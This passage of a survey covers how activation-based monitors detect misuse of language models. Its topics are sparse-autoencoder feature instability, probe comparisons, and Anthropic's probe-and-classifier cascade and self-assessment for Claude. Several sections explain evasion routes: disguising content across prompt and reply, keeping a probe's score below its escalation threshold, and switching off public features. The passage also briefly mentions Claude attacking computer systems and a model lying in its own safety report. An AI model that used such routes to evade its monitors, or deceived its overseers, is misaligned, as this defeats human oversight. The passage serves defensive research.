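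Absorption is probably not the whole explanation. Bolik and colleagues found similar losses in SAEs designed to reduce it. The evidence from Chanin and colleagues concerns spelling, and absorption may be more or less common among features for harm.

More generally, several sets of features may describe the same activation about equally well. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its closest counterpart in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. Only 42% of features were shared in Pythia-160M, a small model, and 30% in Llama 3 8B. Many of the unshared features had convincing labels. A company that retrains its SAE therefore can't assume that the feature its monitor relied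 on will reappear.

Both dictionaries can be correct despite these differences. For example, one might describe the activation (4, 4, 2) with three features that point along the three axes, at strengths of 4, 4 and 2. The other might use a single feature with the direction (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), at a strength of 6. Both descriptions are exact, but the single feature's highest cosine similarity with any of the other three is 0.67, so by the usual rule the dictionaries have no feature in common here.

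Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that across 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2, most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The features that rarely reappeared still covered much the same region of activation space in each run, as if each SAE had divided that region differently. Removing these features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed.

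Neither of these studies reworded any text, so their connection to the synonym result is an inference. If two combinations of features fit an activation almost equally well, a small change in the activation could make the SAE switch from one to the other. Standard training does not discourage this and can make it worse. When Huang and colleagues raised the number of active features from 32 to 128, reconstruction improved, but the average sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.645 to 0.497.

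### How much a monitor would suffer

The overlap ratio gives every feature equal weight, including features for punctuation or style that no safety monitor would use. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, provide a better measure for single features. They showed a language model several texts that activate a feature, asked it to write similar ones, and measured the fraction of new texts on which the feature fired. For Gemma-2-2B, the average fraction was between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in dictionaries with a million.

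Those averages are much more reassuring than a 30% turnover, but they leave out many features. Tian and colleagues excluded any feature that fired too rarely, and any that often failed to fire on shortened versions of its own examples. This removed 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries. Even among the rest, 82 of 1,347 features with very high label scores fired on half or fewer of the similar texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Poor test texts don't explain these failures. Human judges rated 79% of the texts on which features had failed to fire as indistinguishable from real examples, and gave 83% of the real examples the same rating.

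A developer would therefore have to test each feature before relying on it. Reading the features at more tokens could also help. Li and colleagues read them at one token, whereas the toxicity detector in *Qwen-Scope* checks several features on every token, which gives it many chances to catch a harmful text. It may also raise more false alarms as a result.

Testers who had the model's weights and its SAE produced the largest changes. Someone who can only send text could try synonyms, but in this study synonyms never switched off the strongest features. The serious risk is to services built on open models with public SAEs. A company that trains its own SAE and keeps it secret may gain some protection because SAEs differ from one another, but these studies did not test that.

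It's also hard to say how the results would carry over to the largest commercial models, since Li and colleagues tested nothing above 9 billion parameters. Bolik and colleagues' work makes it unlikely that turnover occurs only in very small models. Larger dictionaries may not reduce turnover. In the synonym test, overlap was 2 to 3 points lower with the larger dictionary in both Gemma models, and Tian and colleagues found that larger dictionaries had less reliable features.

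### Attempts to build steadier dictionaries

Li and colleagues write that their findings "should not be read as a verdict against SAEs". They propose removing noise from SAE readings and using tests like theirs to filter out unreliable features. Researchers made some progress on training methods in 2026, but none of the methods below has solved the problem.

Huang and colleagues added a training penalty for cases where a feature active on a text scores too close to its nearest competitors on a paraphrase. On GPT-2, the sensitivity of rare features rose from 0.467 to 0.555 on texts they had not used to design the method, with almost no loss in reconstruction. The method gained 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and nothing on Gemma-2-9B. A cruder method, which widened the gap at the cutoff for all texts, quadrupled the reconstruction error and made rare features less stable.

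Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, replaced a random 30% of the words in their training text with an ellipsis. This breaks up words that usually occur together, which should weaken the training incentive for absorption. With 20 active features per token, the autoencoders' score for freedom from absorption rose from 86.1 to 88.5 in Pythia-160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 in Gemma-2-2B. Detectors built on the features also did slightly better on unfamiliar data, but still did worse than probes on the raw activations. The experiments did not include single-word changes.

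Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several training runs and built a new SAE from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much of the variation in the activations as an ordinary SAE. Its readings might also be less sensitive to wording, because the unstable features left out of it respond disproportionately to surface details. Of the automatic labels for unstable features, 39% mentioned fragments of words, compared with 11% for stable ones. Nobody has checked whether the pooled SAE gives steadier readings of paraphrases.

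SAEs may still be useful for defence in other ways, even if their feature readings are unstable. Saiyed and colleagues cite the fragility that Li and colleagues found, but their own defence passes the model's activations through an SAE without anyone interpreting the features. In Gemma-2-9B, it worked best when the SAE kept the fewest features active. Attacks prepared against the undefended model succeeded 0.9% of the time with about 11 active features per token, and 21.2% of the time with about 310.

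For monitors that interpret features, Huang and colleagues recommend publishing sensitivity to paraphrase alongside the usual measures of quality. Measuring this takes one extra pass over a set of paraphrases. It was the only measure they ran that distinguished two sparse autoencoders with nearly identical reconstruction error and numbers of active features.

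## Whether sparse features make better detectors than simpler tools

Unstable readings would matter less if detectors built on sparse features still caught more harm than other detectors. In preliminary work published in October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic found that classifiers built on SAE features did slightly better than classifiers built on raw activations on a test of biology-related misuse. But most of the larger comparisons that followed in 2025 favoured simpler tools.

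### What a dictionary could add

A linear probe on raw activations can pick up accidents of how somebody collected its training examples. Suppose every harmful example is an instruction and every harmless one is a question. In a toy activation with one number for harmful intent and one for being phrased as an instruction, a probe could learn to add the two:

| Request | Harmful intent | Phrased as instruction | Sum of both | Intent alone |
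|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction (training) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Harmless question (training) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful question (new) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless instruction (new) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sum separates the training examples perfectly but gives both new requests the same score. A detector that uses only an "intent" feature still classifies both correctly. This is the argument for an SAE probe, a linear probe whose inputs are a few feature strengths instead of the whole activation. With fewer inputs, it is less able to fit accidental patterns in the training examples.

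The same restriction should make an SAE probe slightly worse than a raw probe on familiar data, because a raw probe can also use signals too weak to activate a feature. On unfamiliar data, one might expect the SAE probe to do better. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind expected roughly this pattern before they tested it in 2025. But the SAE probe may not do better on unfamiliar data if the dictionary also has an "instruction" feature, because that feature separates the training examples just as well and the probe could rely on it instead.

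### Familiar inputs, with plenty of data and with little

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 datasets, each posing a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core tests on Llama-3.1-8B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average strengths differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They compared these probes with logistic regression on the raw activations (an ordinary linear probe) and four other standard classifiers.

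They scored each detector by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

If researchers try many SAEs and report whichever does best on the test data, some will win by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues picked a method for each task using validation data, then scored it on separate test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance.

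Kantamneni and colleagues made the task harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one answer far more common than the other, or flipping up to half of the labels. SAE probes brought no average improvement in any of these settings. Across eight SAE designs published between 2023 and 2024, newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

OpenAI's results were more favourable to SAEs. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) tested a snapshot of ChatGPT-4o, a commercial model, using a dictionary of about 512,000 features. The four tasks were detecting harassment and violence in 2,610 passages labelled by experts, false answers among 10,000 replies to factual questions, and sentiment in about 10,000 film reviews. The SAE probe generally beat a plain probe on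 the last token, but did worse on sentiment when training data was scarce.

They also tried prompted probing, which adds a question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and probes the activation at the end of that question. Prompted probing worked best when there were few labelled examples, and SAE probes caught up only when there were many. With no labels, asking the model and comparing its scores for "Yes" and "No" was a reasonable start. Given enough data, every kind of probe could beat this approach, by a wide margin on false answers.

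The choice therefore depends on how much computation a developer can spare. Prompted probing runs the model a second time over the passage, although several questions can share most of that run if each is placed after the passage. An SAE needs most of its computation beforehand. Tillman and Mossing trained theirs on 136 billion tokens and then 7.7 billion more from chat-formatted conversations. They recommend prompted probing if the second run is practical, SAE probes if it isn't but training an SAE is, and plain probes if neither is. Combining prompts with SAE features added little.

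They also mention anecdotally that a much smaller model trained specifically for moderation matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence. A company that wants to screen for a fixed list of categories may not need any of these probes.

### Reading the whole message

These studies' results probably differ partly because their detectors use activations from different tokens. In a long message, one dangerous sentence may have little effect on the activations at the last token. OpenAI's SAE probe used max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text. A feature with strengths 0, 4 and 0 on three tokens gets a 4, so the detector can still pick up a concept that appears only once.

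Max-pooling makes little sense for raw activations, whose individual numbers usually have no meaning of their own. If two tokens have the activations (3, −1) and (−2, 4), pooling gives (3, 4), a combination that occurred on neither token. A plain probe needs a different way to cover the whole text, and Kantamneni and colleagues built one, called an attention probe:

score = Σₜ aₜ (v · hₜ), where aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · hₛ)

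Here hₜ is the activation at token t. Training fits two vectors, q and v, where q · hₜ sets how much weight token t gets and v · hₜ is the token's own score. Suppose three tokens have q · h values of 0, 3 and 0, and v · h values of −1, 4 and −1. The middle token gets 91% of the weight, and the probe's overall score is about 3.5. A probe that applied v to the last token alone would give −1.

SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Max-pooled SAE probes beat last-token baselines on 19.6%, but this fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues let the baselines use attention too. They suggest that the early Anthropic result may also reflect a weak baseline, since it max-pooled raw activations, which works poorly. Their own conclusions changed as they improved the baselines, and *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion post to their paper,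 describes the newer results as "substantially more negative".

Tillman and Mossing found that pooled SAE features beat a last-token probe on a large commercial model, but they did not compare their SAE probes with attention probes, so some or all of the gain could come from reading more tokens. The sentiment exception fits that explanation. An SAE probe restricted to the last token of each film review did better than the pooled version, presumably because the last token already summarised the review and the others mostly added noise.

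### Unfamiliar inputs

A safety monitor has to work on texts unlike its training data, since people trying to evade it will try unusual ones. Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on eight altered datasets, translating some and changing names in others. Probes trained on raw activations generally performed better than SAE probes.

A single feature detected whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Kantamneni and colleagues also had a language model rank features by relevance and discarded the ones it considered spurious. On two tasks this raised AUC by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the SAE probes had lost on the altered data. Irrelevant features therefore explain only a little of the problem, which arose mostly because the relevant features were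 too narrow.

Smith and colleagues ran the test closest to a real safety monitor. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B to detect harmful intent, counting a request as harmful even if a jailbreak had succeeded. They added jailbreak text to some harmful requests, and made harmless examples that look dangerous by wrapping a harmful request in an innocent task, such as counting its words. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested generalisation on another 3,850, which came from different sources and used jailbreaks and innocent tasks that were not in the training set.

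The plain linear probe scored an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. No single SAE feature matched it, even on the training set. Probes using five or more SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar data but did noticeably worse on the new jailbreaks, the reverse of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

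Part of the loss happens in the SAE itself. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, AUC dropped by about 0.002 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. So the reconstruction error contained information that hardly mattered until the inputs changed. They also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, that the dictionary may lack some of the concepts it needs, or that features for accidental cues may be as clear as features for real ones. Their experiments can't separate these explanations.

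The near-perfect score warrants some caution because nobody adapted the jailbreaks to the probe, and because AUC measures ranking, not the number of false alarms at a usable threshold. Tests of the probes in Anthropic's safeguards for Claude are better evidence on both points.

OpenAI's study found a similar weakness in SAE probes trained on English passages, which generalised worse to other languages than plain last-token probes did. Prompted probes generalised well. The methods performed more alike when the shift was from single messages to longer conversations. Li and colleagues also found that a raw probe stayed accurate while the SAE reading changed. Together, these results make it hard to argue for SAE features on grounds of robustness.

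### Do refusal features recognise new jailbreaks?

By contrast, a result from Yeo and colleagues appears to favor sparse features. In both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, they trained one probe on the raw activations and another on only the refusal features they had identified, using plainly worded harmful and harmless requests. They then tested both probes on plain harmful requests and on disguised ones that had succeeded as jailbreaks. On the disguised requests, the refusal-feature probe was 85% accurate in Gemma, against 52% for the raw probe, and 66% accurate in Llama, against 3%.

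Accuracy has an unusual meaning here. Yeo and colleagues wanted to know whether a probe could isolate the model's refusal signal, and a successful jailbreak doesn't trigger refusal, so they counted "harmless" as the right answer for it. A monitor for harmful requests should give the opposite answer. Converting their figures into the share of requests that each probe called harmful changes the picture:

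| Model | Probe | Plain harmful requests | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Raw activations | 85% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Refusal features | 88% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Raw activations | 97% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal features | 83% | 34% |

As a harm monitor, the refusal-feature probe would have missed 85% of the successful jailbreaks in Gemma and 66% in Llama. The raw Llama probe would have caught nearly all of Llama's. This doesn't prove that the raw probe is a good detector, because all the test requests were harmful and a detector that flags everything would also score very well. A random control probe in Llama labeled 99% of both groups harmful.

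The experiment by Yeo and colleagues shows that refusal features track whether the model will refuse, even when the wording is new to the probe. A monitor could combine these features with a separate harm detector, and flag a reply for review when the detector indicates a harmful request but the features indicate that the model won't refuse. Yeo and colleagues did not test this combination.

### Detectors chosen without labelled examples

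All of these probes need labelled data. When a new kind of misuse appears, a developer may have a description of it but no examples. Shone and Dunlap studied this situation in November 2026, using open-weight models' own MLP neurons.

A neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream, so it can be interpreted through both the passages that make it fire and what it writes. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons using this evidence and automated descriptions, without labelled examples or an SAE. The neurons generally beat keyword and similarity searches but usually did not beat trained classifiers, so they seem most useful as a stopgap while a developer collects examples.

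Checking a neuron's output can show that the description of when it fires is misleading. In Llama-3.1-8B, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when it fires doesn't mention the name. Someone who saw only the password-cracking example might include this neuron in a hacking detector, which would then wrongly flag text about the Gospel of John.

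GAVEL (Governance via Activation-based Verification and Extensible Logic) uses rules that combine readable "cognitive elements" to detect specific threats, such as phishing attacks. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) describes these elements as patterns of activation that stand for things like creating content or personal information. The researchers, who were due to present the method at the Black Hat security conference, want an open collection of elements and rules modelled on Snort and YARA, which security teams use to share rules for recognising network attacks and malware.

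Requiring several elements to be present together should reduce false alarms, but it also misses more attacks. For example, if a rule needs three elements, each element's detector might catch 90% of true cases and wrongly flag 5% of other texts. If the errors are independent, the rule catches 0.9³, or 73%, of the attacks and flags 0.05³, or one in 8,000, of the texts that contain none of the elements. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so both figures could be well off.

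SC Media also reports that activation analysis is independent of language and can detect malicious intent in prompts altered to evade filters, but its article gives no error rates. The "living room" feature and OpenAI's English-trained SAE probes both failed when the language changed. GAVEL's elements may do better, but someone would have to test each of them in several languages before relying on a shared rule.

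### What readability is worth, and to whom

The best-documented benefit of readable features is finding faults in training data. When Smith and colleagues looked at which features best separated harmful from harmless requests, one of the best responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this before training the final probes, so the raw probe that beat the SAE probes had itself benefited from an SAE. They doubt they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, except by reading the data.

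Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's. A feature with an AUC of 0.82 responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation, because the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They could also find this fault with the raw probe, which scored punctuation highest when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text. A raw probe can therefore be inspected too, but it takes more effort than with an SAE, which splits the detector into parts, many of them already labelled on public sites.

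A detector that uses only a few features is also easier to check. An OpenAI harassment detector with just ten features was competitive when it had plenty of training data. In principle, a reviewer could see which of the ten had activated on a flagged message and overrule the detector if the reason was poor. None of these studies measured whether reviewers would decide better with that information, and wrong labels could mislead them. For example, one of Kantamneni and colleagues' features identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

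Readability could also help an attacker. If the monitor uses a public dictionary, an attacker can use the labels to find which features to switch off, and can see from a published rule requiring three elements that hiding any one is enough to evade it. Keeping secret which features a monitor uses would remove much of this help, but it would also rule out the kind of open collection that GAVEL's developers want.

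An attacker who has the weights of both a raw probe and the model can lower the probe's score without knowing what any direction means. So a detector's readability probably matters most for attackers with less skill or less access. None of these comparisons tested this by using an adaptive attacker against a readable detector and an unreadable one of equal accuracy.

### Where the laboratories went next

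After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made basic SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues wrote that SAEs were unlikely to be a "game-changer" and that the field had probably invested too much in them. They also pointed to disappointing results elsewhere on steering and on removing knowledge from models. The team still kept SAEs as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour.

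In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe their team's broader shift from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on concrete tasks. They regret spending much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations for a given number of features, because it was unclear what those gains meant. The prediction that a readable classifier would be more robust, they write, "by and large seems to have been false".

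Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar move over the following year. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team had focused on breaking models into interpretable components, but now gave more weight to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its two main applied efforts are monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words, and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, including in recent incidents where Claude attacked real computer systems. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations.

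## Anthropic's layered classifiers for Claude

Anthropic already guards a commercial model with a detector that reads activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which a linear probe checks every conversation while Claude is replying and passes suspicious ones to a separate language model, which reads the text. The probe uses raw activations, which fits the evidence that SAE features make weaker detectors. The system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

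### From two classifiers to one

The separate language model is a constitutional classifier. To train one, Anthropic writes a constitution, a set of rules about what Claude may and may not help with, and has language models generate example conversations from it. Under these rules, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons.

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the newer work, the first generation of classifiers, from 2025, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%.

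That generation used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for Claude's reply. Anthropic's testers later found that attackers could spread out or disguise harmful content so that neither the prompt nor the reply looked dangerous alone. Such tricks also make the model worse at the task. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. The gap between those two scores suggests that an attacker could find a trick that lowers accuracy even less.

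Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt and checks again as the reply grows. Disguising a harmful reply is harder when the classifier can also read the instructions that set up the disguise. In tests, this roughly halved the rate at which attackers found serious weaknesses. But the defence needed 50% more compute, because a larger model now had to check every reply. The probe was a way to reduce that compute.

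### How the probe scores a reply

At each token t, the probe computes

z_t = w · ψ_t + b

where ψ_t joins the token's activations from every layer into one long list. In a model with the dimensions of Qwen3.5-27B, that list would have 64 × 5,120 = 327,680 numbers. Using fewer layers made the probe worse. With all of them, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded on a stored set of roughly 7,000 exchanges from earlier testing.

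A reply can have thousands of tokens, and a single odd score could block a harmless one. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained the probe on the average of the last 16 scores:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

Suppose one token in a chemistry answer scores 10 and the other fifteen score −2. The average is (10 − 30)/16 = −1.25, so a probe that flags anything above zero lets the answer through. Sixteen tokens that score 2 each have an average of 2, and the probe flags them. When the model is in use, an exponential moving average does the same job more cheaply:

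s_t = a z_t + (1 − a) s_{t−1}

Here a is a fixed number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly old scores lose influence. The system needs to store only the previous value of s, instead of 16 separate scores.

Training poses another problem, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Imagine two conversations that open with the same harmless paragraph, after which one turns dangerous. An ordinary training loss would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared opening, since half of the examples that start this way have the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each position a weight:

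loss = Σ_t w_t · ℓ(y, z̄_t), where w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and ℓ is the usual penalty for assigning a low probability to the right label. The constant τ controls how sharply the weights favour high scores, and is 1 in the experiments.

If the smoothed scores at three positions are −3, −1 and 4, their weights are about 0.001, 0.007 and 0.992. In a harmful exchange, the first two positions therefore have almost no effect on training, and the probe can still score the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the score of 4 is a mistake, and because it gets nearly all the weight, training lowers it sharply. This is the right priority for a detector that can cut off a reply because of one high score. Smoothing and weighting each improved the probe, and using both worked best.

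The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion. On the stored attacks, the probe did nearly as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason not to block requests based on the probe alone.

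### What escalation costs

A cascade runs a cheap detector on all traffic and an expensive one only on the share f that the cheap one escalates:

total cost = cost of the cheap check + f × cost of the expensive check

Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade without a probe, in which a language model checked all traffic and escalated about 10% of it to a classifier about three times its size. If running the larger classifier on everything takes 100 units of compute, the cascade took 33 + 0.10 × 100 = 43, and the smaller model accounted for 77% of that. Escalating fewer exchanges would therefore have saved little, and saving more required a first check that used less compute.

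In the system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe runs first. It uses almost no compute and escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so total compute is about 0 + 0.055 × 100 = 5.5. This is roughly an eighth of the earlier cascade's compute, which matches the saving Cunningham and colleagues report.

The probe can be oversensitive because escalation doesn't interrupt the user. It escalates about 550 of every 10,000 exchanges, and the full system refuses about 5.

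The cost formula comes from *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a study of cheap monitors that is now mainly of historical interest. It tested probes on the older Claude 3 Sonnet family. A probe with a moving average performed about as well as a separate classifier that cost 2% as much to run as the main model. Using the probe as the first stage of a cascade cut costs more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. Retraining only the main model's last layer worked better still, slightly beating a separate classifier that cost 25% as much to run as the main model. But the test attacks were aimed at other defences, and the study warned that probes might do worse against someone attacking them directly.

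### Why different errors help

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks, and the system flags anything that either detector flags. Out of 1,000 attacks, the first detector misses 100. If the detectors' errors are independent, the second misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of all attacks get through.

Errors are rarely independent, since an attack that is hard for one detector is often hard for another. If both detectors have the miss rate m and their misses have the correlation ρ, then

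share missed by both = m² + ρ m(1 − m)

With m = 0.1, both detectors miss 1% of attacks when ρ is 0, 2.8% when ρ is 0.2 and 5.5% when ρ is 0.5. When ρ is 1, they miss exactly the same attacks, so the second detector adds nothing.

Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the Haiku-based classifier ranked a stored set of attacks less similarly than two text classifiers did, although all three detectors were trained on the same kind of data. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, which takes more compute. They chose each pair's mixing weights on the same attacks used to score it, so the exact results are probably slightly too favorable.

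Flagging whatever either detector flags has a drawback, because the false alarms add up as well. The system for Sonnet 4.5 instead combines the two scores for escalated exchanges:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Each detector can correct the other's mistakes, as these invented scores show, again with a threshold of zero. If the probe gives an attack 3 and the classifier gives it −2, the final score is 1.65 − 0.9 = 0.75 and the system stops the reply. If the probe gives a harmless chemistry question 1 and the classifier gives it −4, the final score is 0.55 − 1.8 = −1.25 and the reply continues.

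This correction works only after escalation. Suppose the probe escalates anything scoring above −1, and an attack would score −3 on the probe and 5 on the classifier. The combined score would be 0.6, enough to stop the reply, but the classifier never runs. Combining the two scores helps prevent false alarms, but an attacker who keeps the probe's score low enough needs to evade only the probe. The 2025 study had already described this danger. A low escalation threshold reduces it but can't remove it.

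Anthropic argues that Claude's internal representations will be much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. This is plausible, but Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe by itself only on stored attacks, and their live tests were of the whole system.

### What the attackers found

Anthropic invited red-teamers to attack its system so that it could find weaknesses before others did. It gave them eight questions about weapons and, through a bug bounty, paid them to report flaws. An answer counted as harmful if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as a model without safeguards would give. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions, and as a universal jailbreak if it worked on all eight.

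| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Real traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation, separate classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Red-teamers found vulnerabilities at the lowest rate in the system with the probe, at 0.005 per thousand attempts. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours.

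These counts are too small to rank the systems precisely. At the rate for the cascade without a probe, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one with the probe is weak evidence that the probe made the system safer. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments between rounds. A stronger argument for the probe is that it cut the system's compute use to about an eighth, with no sign that the system had become easier to break.

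A bounty can miss a universal jailbreak that exists. Red-teamers in the bounty also found none for the cascade without a probe, but experts working outside the bounty found one, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Published figures for *Constitutional Classifiers++* differ because they describe different systems. One abstract of the paper reports a 5.4-fold reduction in compute, a refusal rate of 0.036% and more than 560,000 attempts for the cascade without a probe. In the conference proceedings, Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction, a refusal rate of 0.05% and more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming for the system with a probe. Both reductions are relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four systems.

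In its summary, Anthropic estimates that applying the system to Claude Opus 4 traffic would add roughly 1% to the cost of running the model. The comparable figure for the first generation is 23.7%. Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87%, measured against the 0.38% it published in 2025. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, they fell by only about a third, and the cascade without a probe refused slightly less than the system with one.

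The 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the new system would have refused, so some of those refusals may have been correct. It comes from a month of real Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, when the system scored conversations without blocking them.

### Claude's reports on its own conversations

Anthropic has since added a detector that works after Claude has replied. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system appends a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a priority for human review and a one-sentence reason.

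The method adds less than 2% to the computation, according to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix). Claude has already processed the conversation and still holds the intermediate results in memory, so it only has to process the new instruction and generate a few tokens.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another model, so they leave out harm that both models miss. A 1% false positive rate means 10,000 flags for every million harmless conversations, which would be far too many for blocking and is why the priority score matters.

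The quality of the reports depends heavily on the model. In a test of four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, at a 1% false positive rate, according to 凤凰网. Claude also detected kinds of harm that Anthropic had left out of its training, such as fraud, where it still caught more than 80% of cases. A linear probe trained for fixed categories would have more trouble with a new kind of misuse.

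A model fooled by a jailbreak may also misjudge the conversation when asked to assess it afterwards. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a separate moderation model, though weaker, is at least isolated from the jailbreak. Self-assessment uses the same weights and the same conversation, including the jailbreak, so it works only if the instruction to assess the conversation overrides the attacker's framing.

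There are reasons to think it often does. Answering a request and classifying it are different tasks, and several studies found that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Anthropic also trains Claude specifically for classification, first on assessments written by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then with reinforcement learning. Training on those assessments adds some outside judgement but also passes on the other model's blind spots. The most useful evidence would be a detection rate for only the conversations in which a jailbreak worked, since those that Claude refused are probably easier to recognise.

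In a less encouraging test, Anthropic used self-assessment to block attacks as they happened, and the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. According to the Chinese article, this is because attackers learn from being blocked which wording triggered the detector, so they can keep trying alternatives. Shared weaknesses may also have contributed, and the success rates alone can't separate the two causes.

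Anthropic therefore uses the reports where users can't see them. Each night, it groups the flags by organisation and refers accounts with several serious ones to its safety staff. This can't prevent the first harmful reply, but it is suited to detecting misuse that takes many conversations. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. According to the Chinese article, in one case a single customer committed more than 100,000 serious violations concerning child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In another, in September, self-assessment led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude to automate investment scams.

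The same article points out that a model that had learned to deceive its users could also lie in its safety report, a limit that matters more as models become more capable. A probe doesn't depend on what the model writes, so it may be more reliable in that case, although it was trained on user misuse, not on deception by the model.

### Automated testing and the pause on releases

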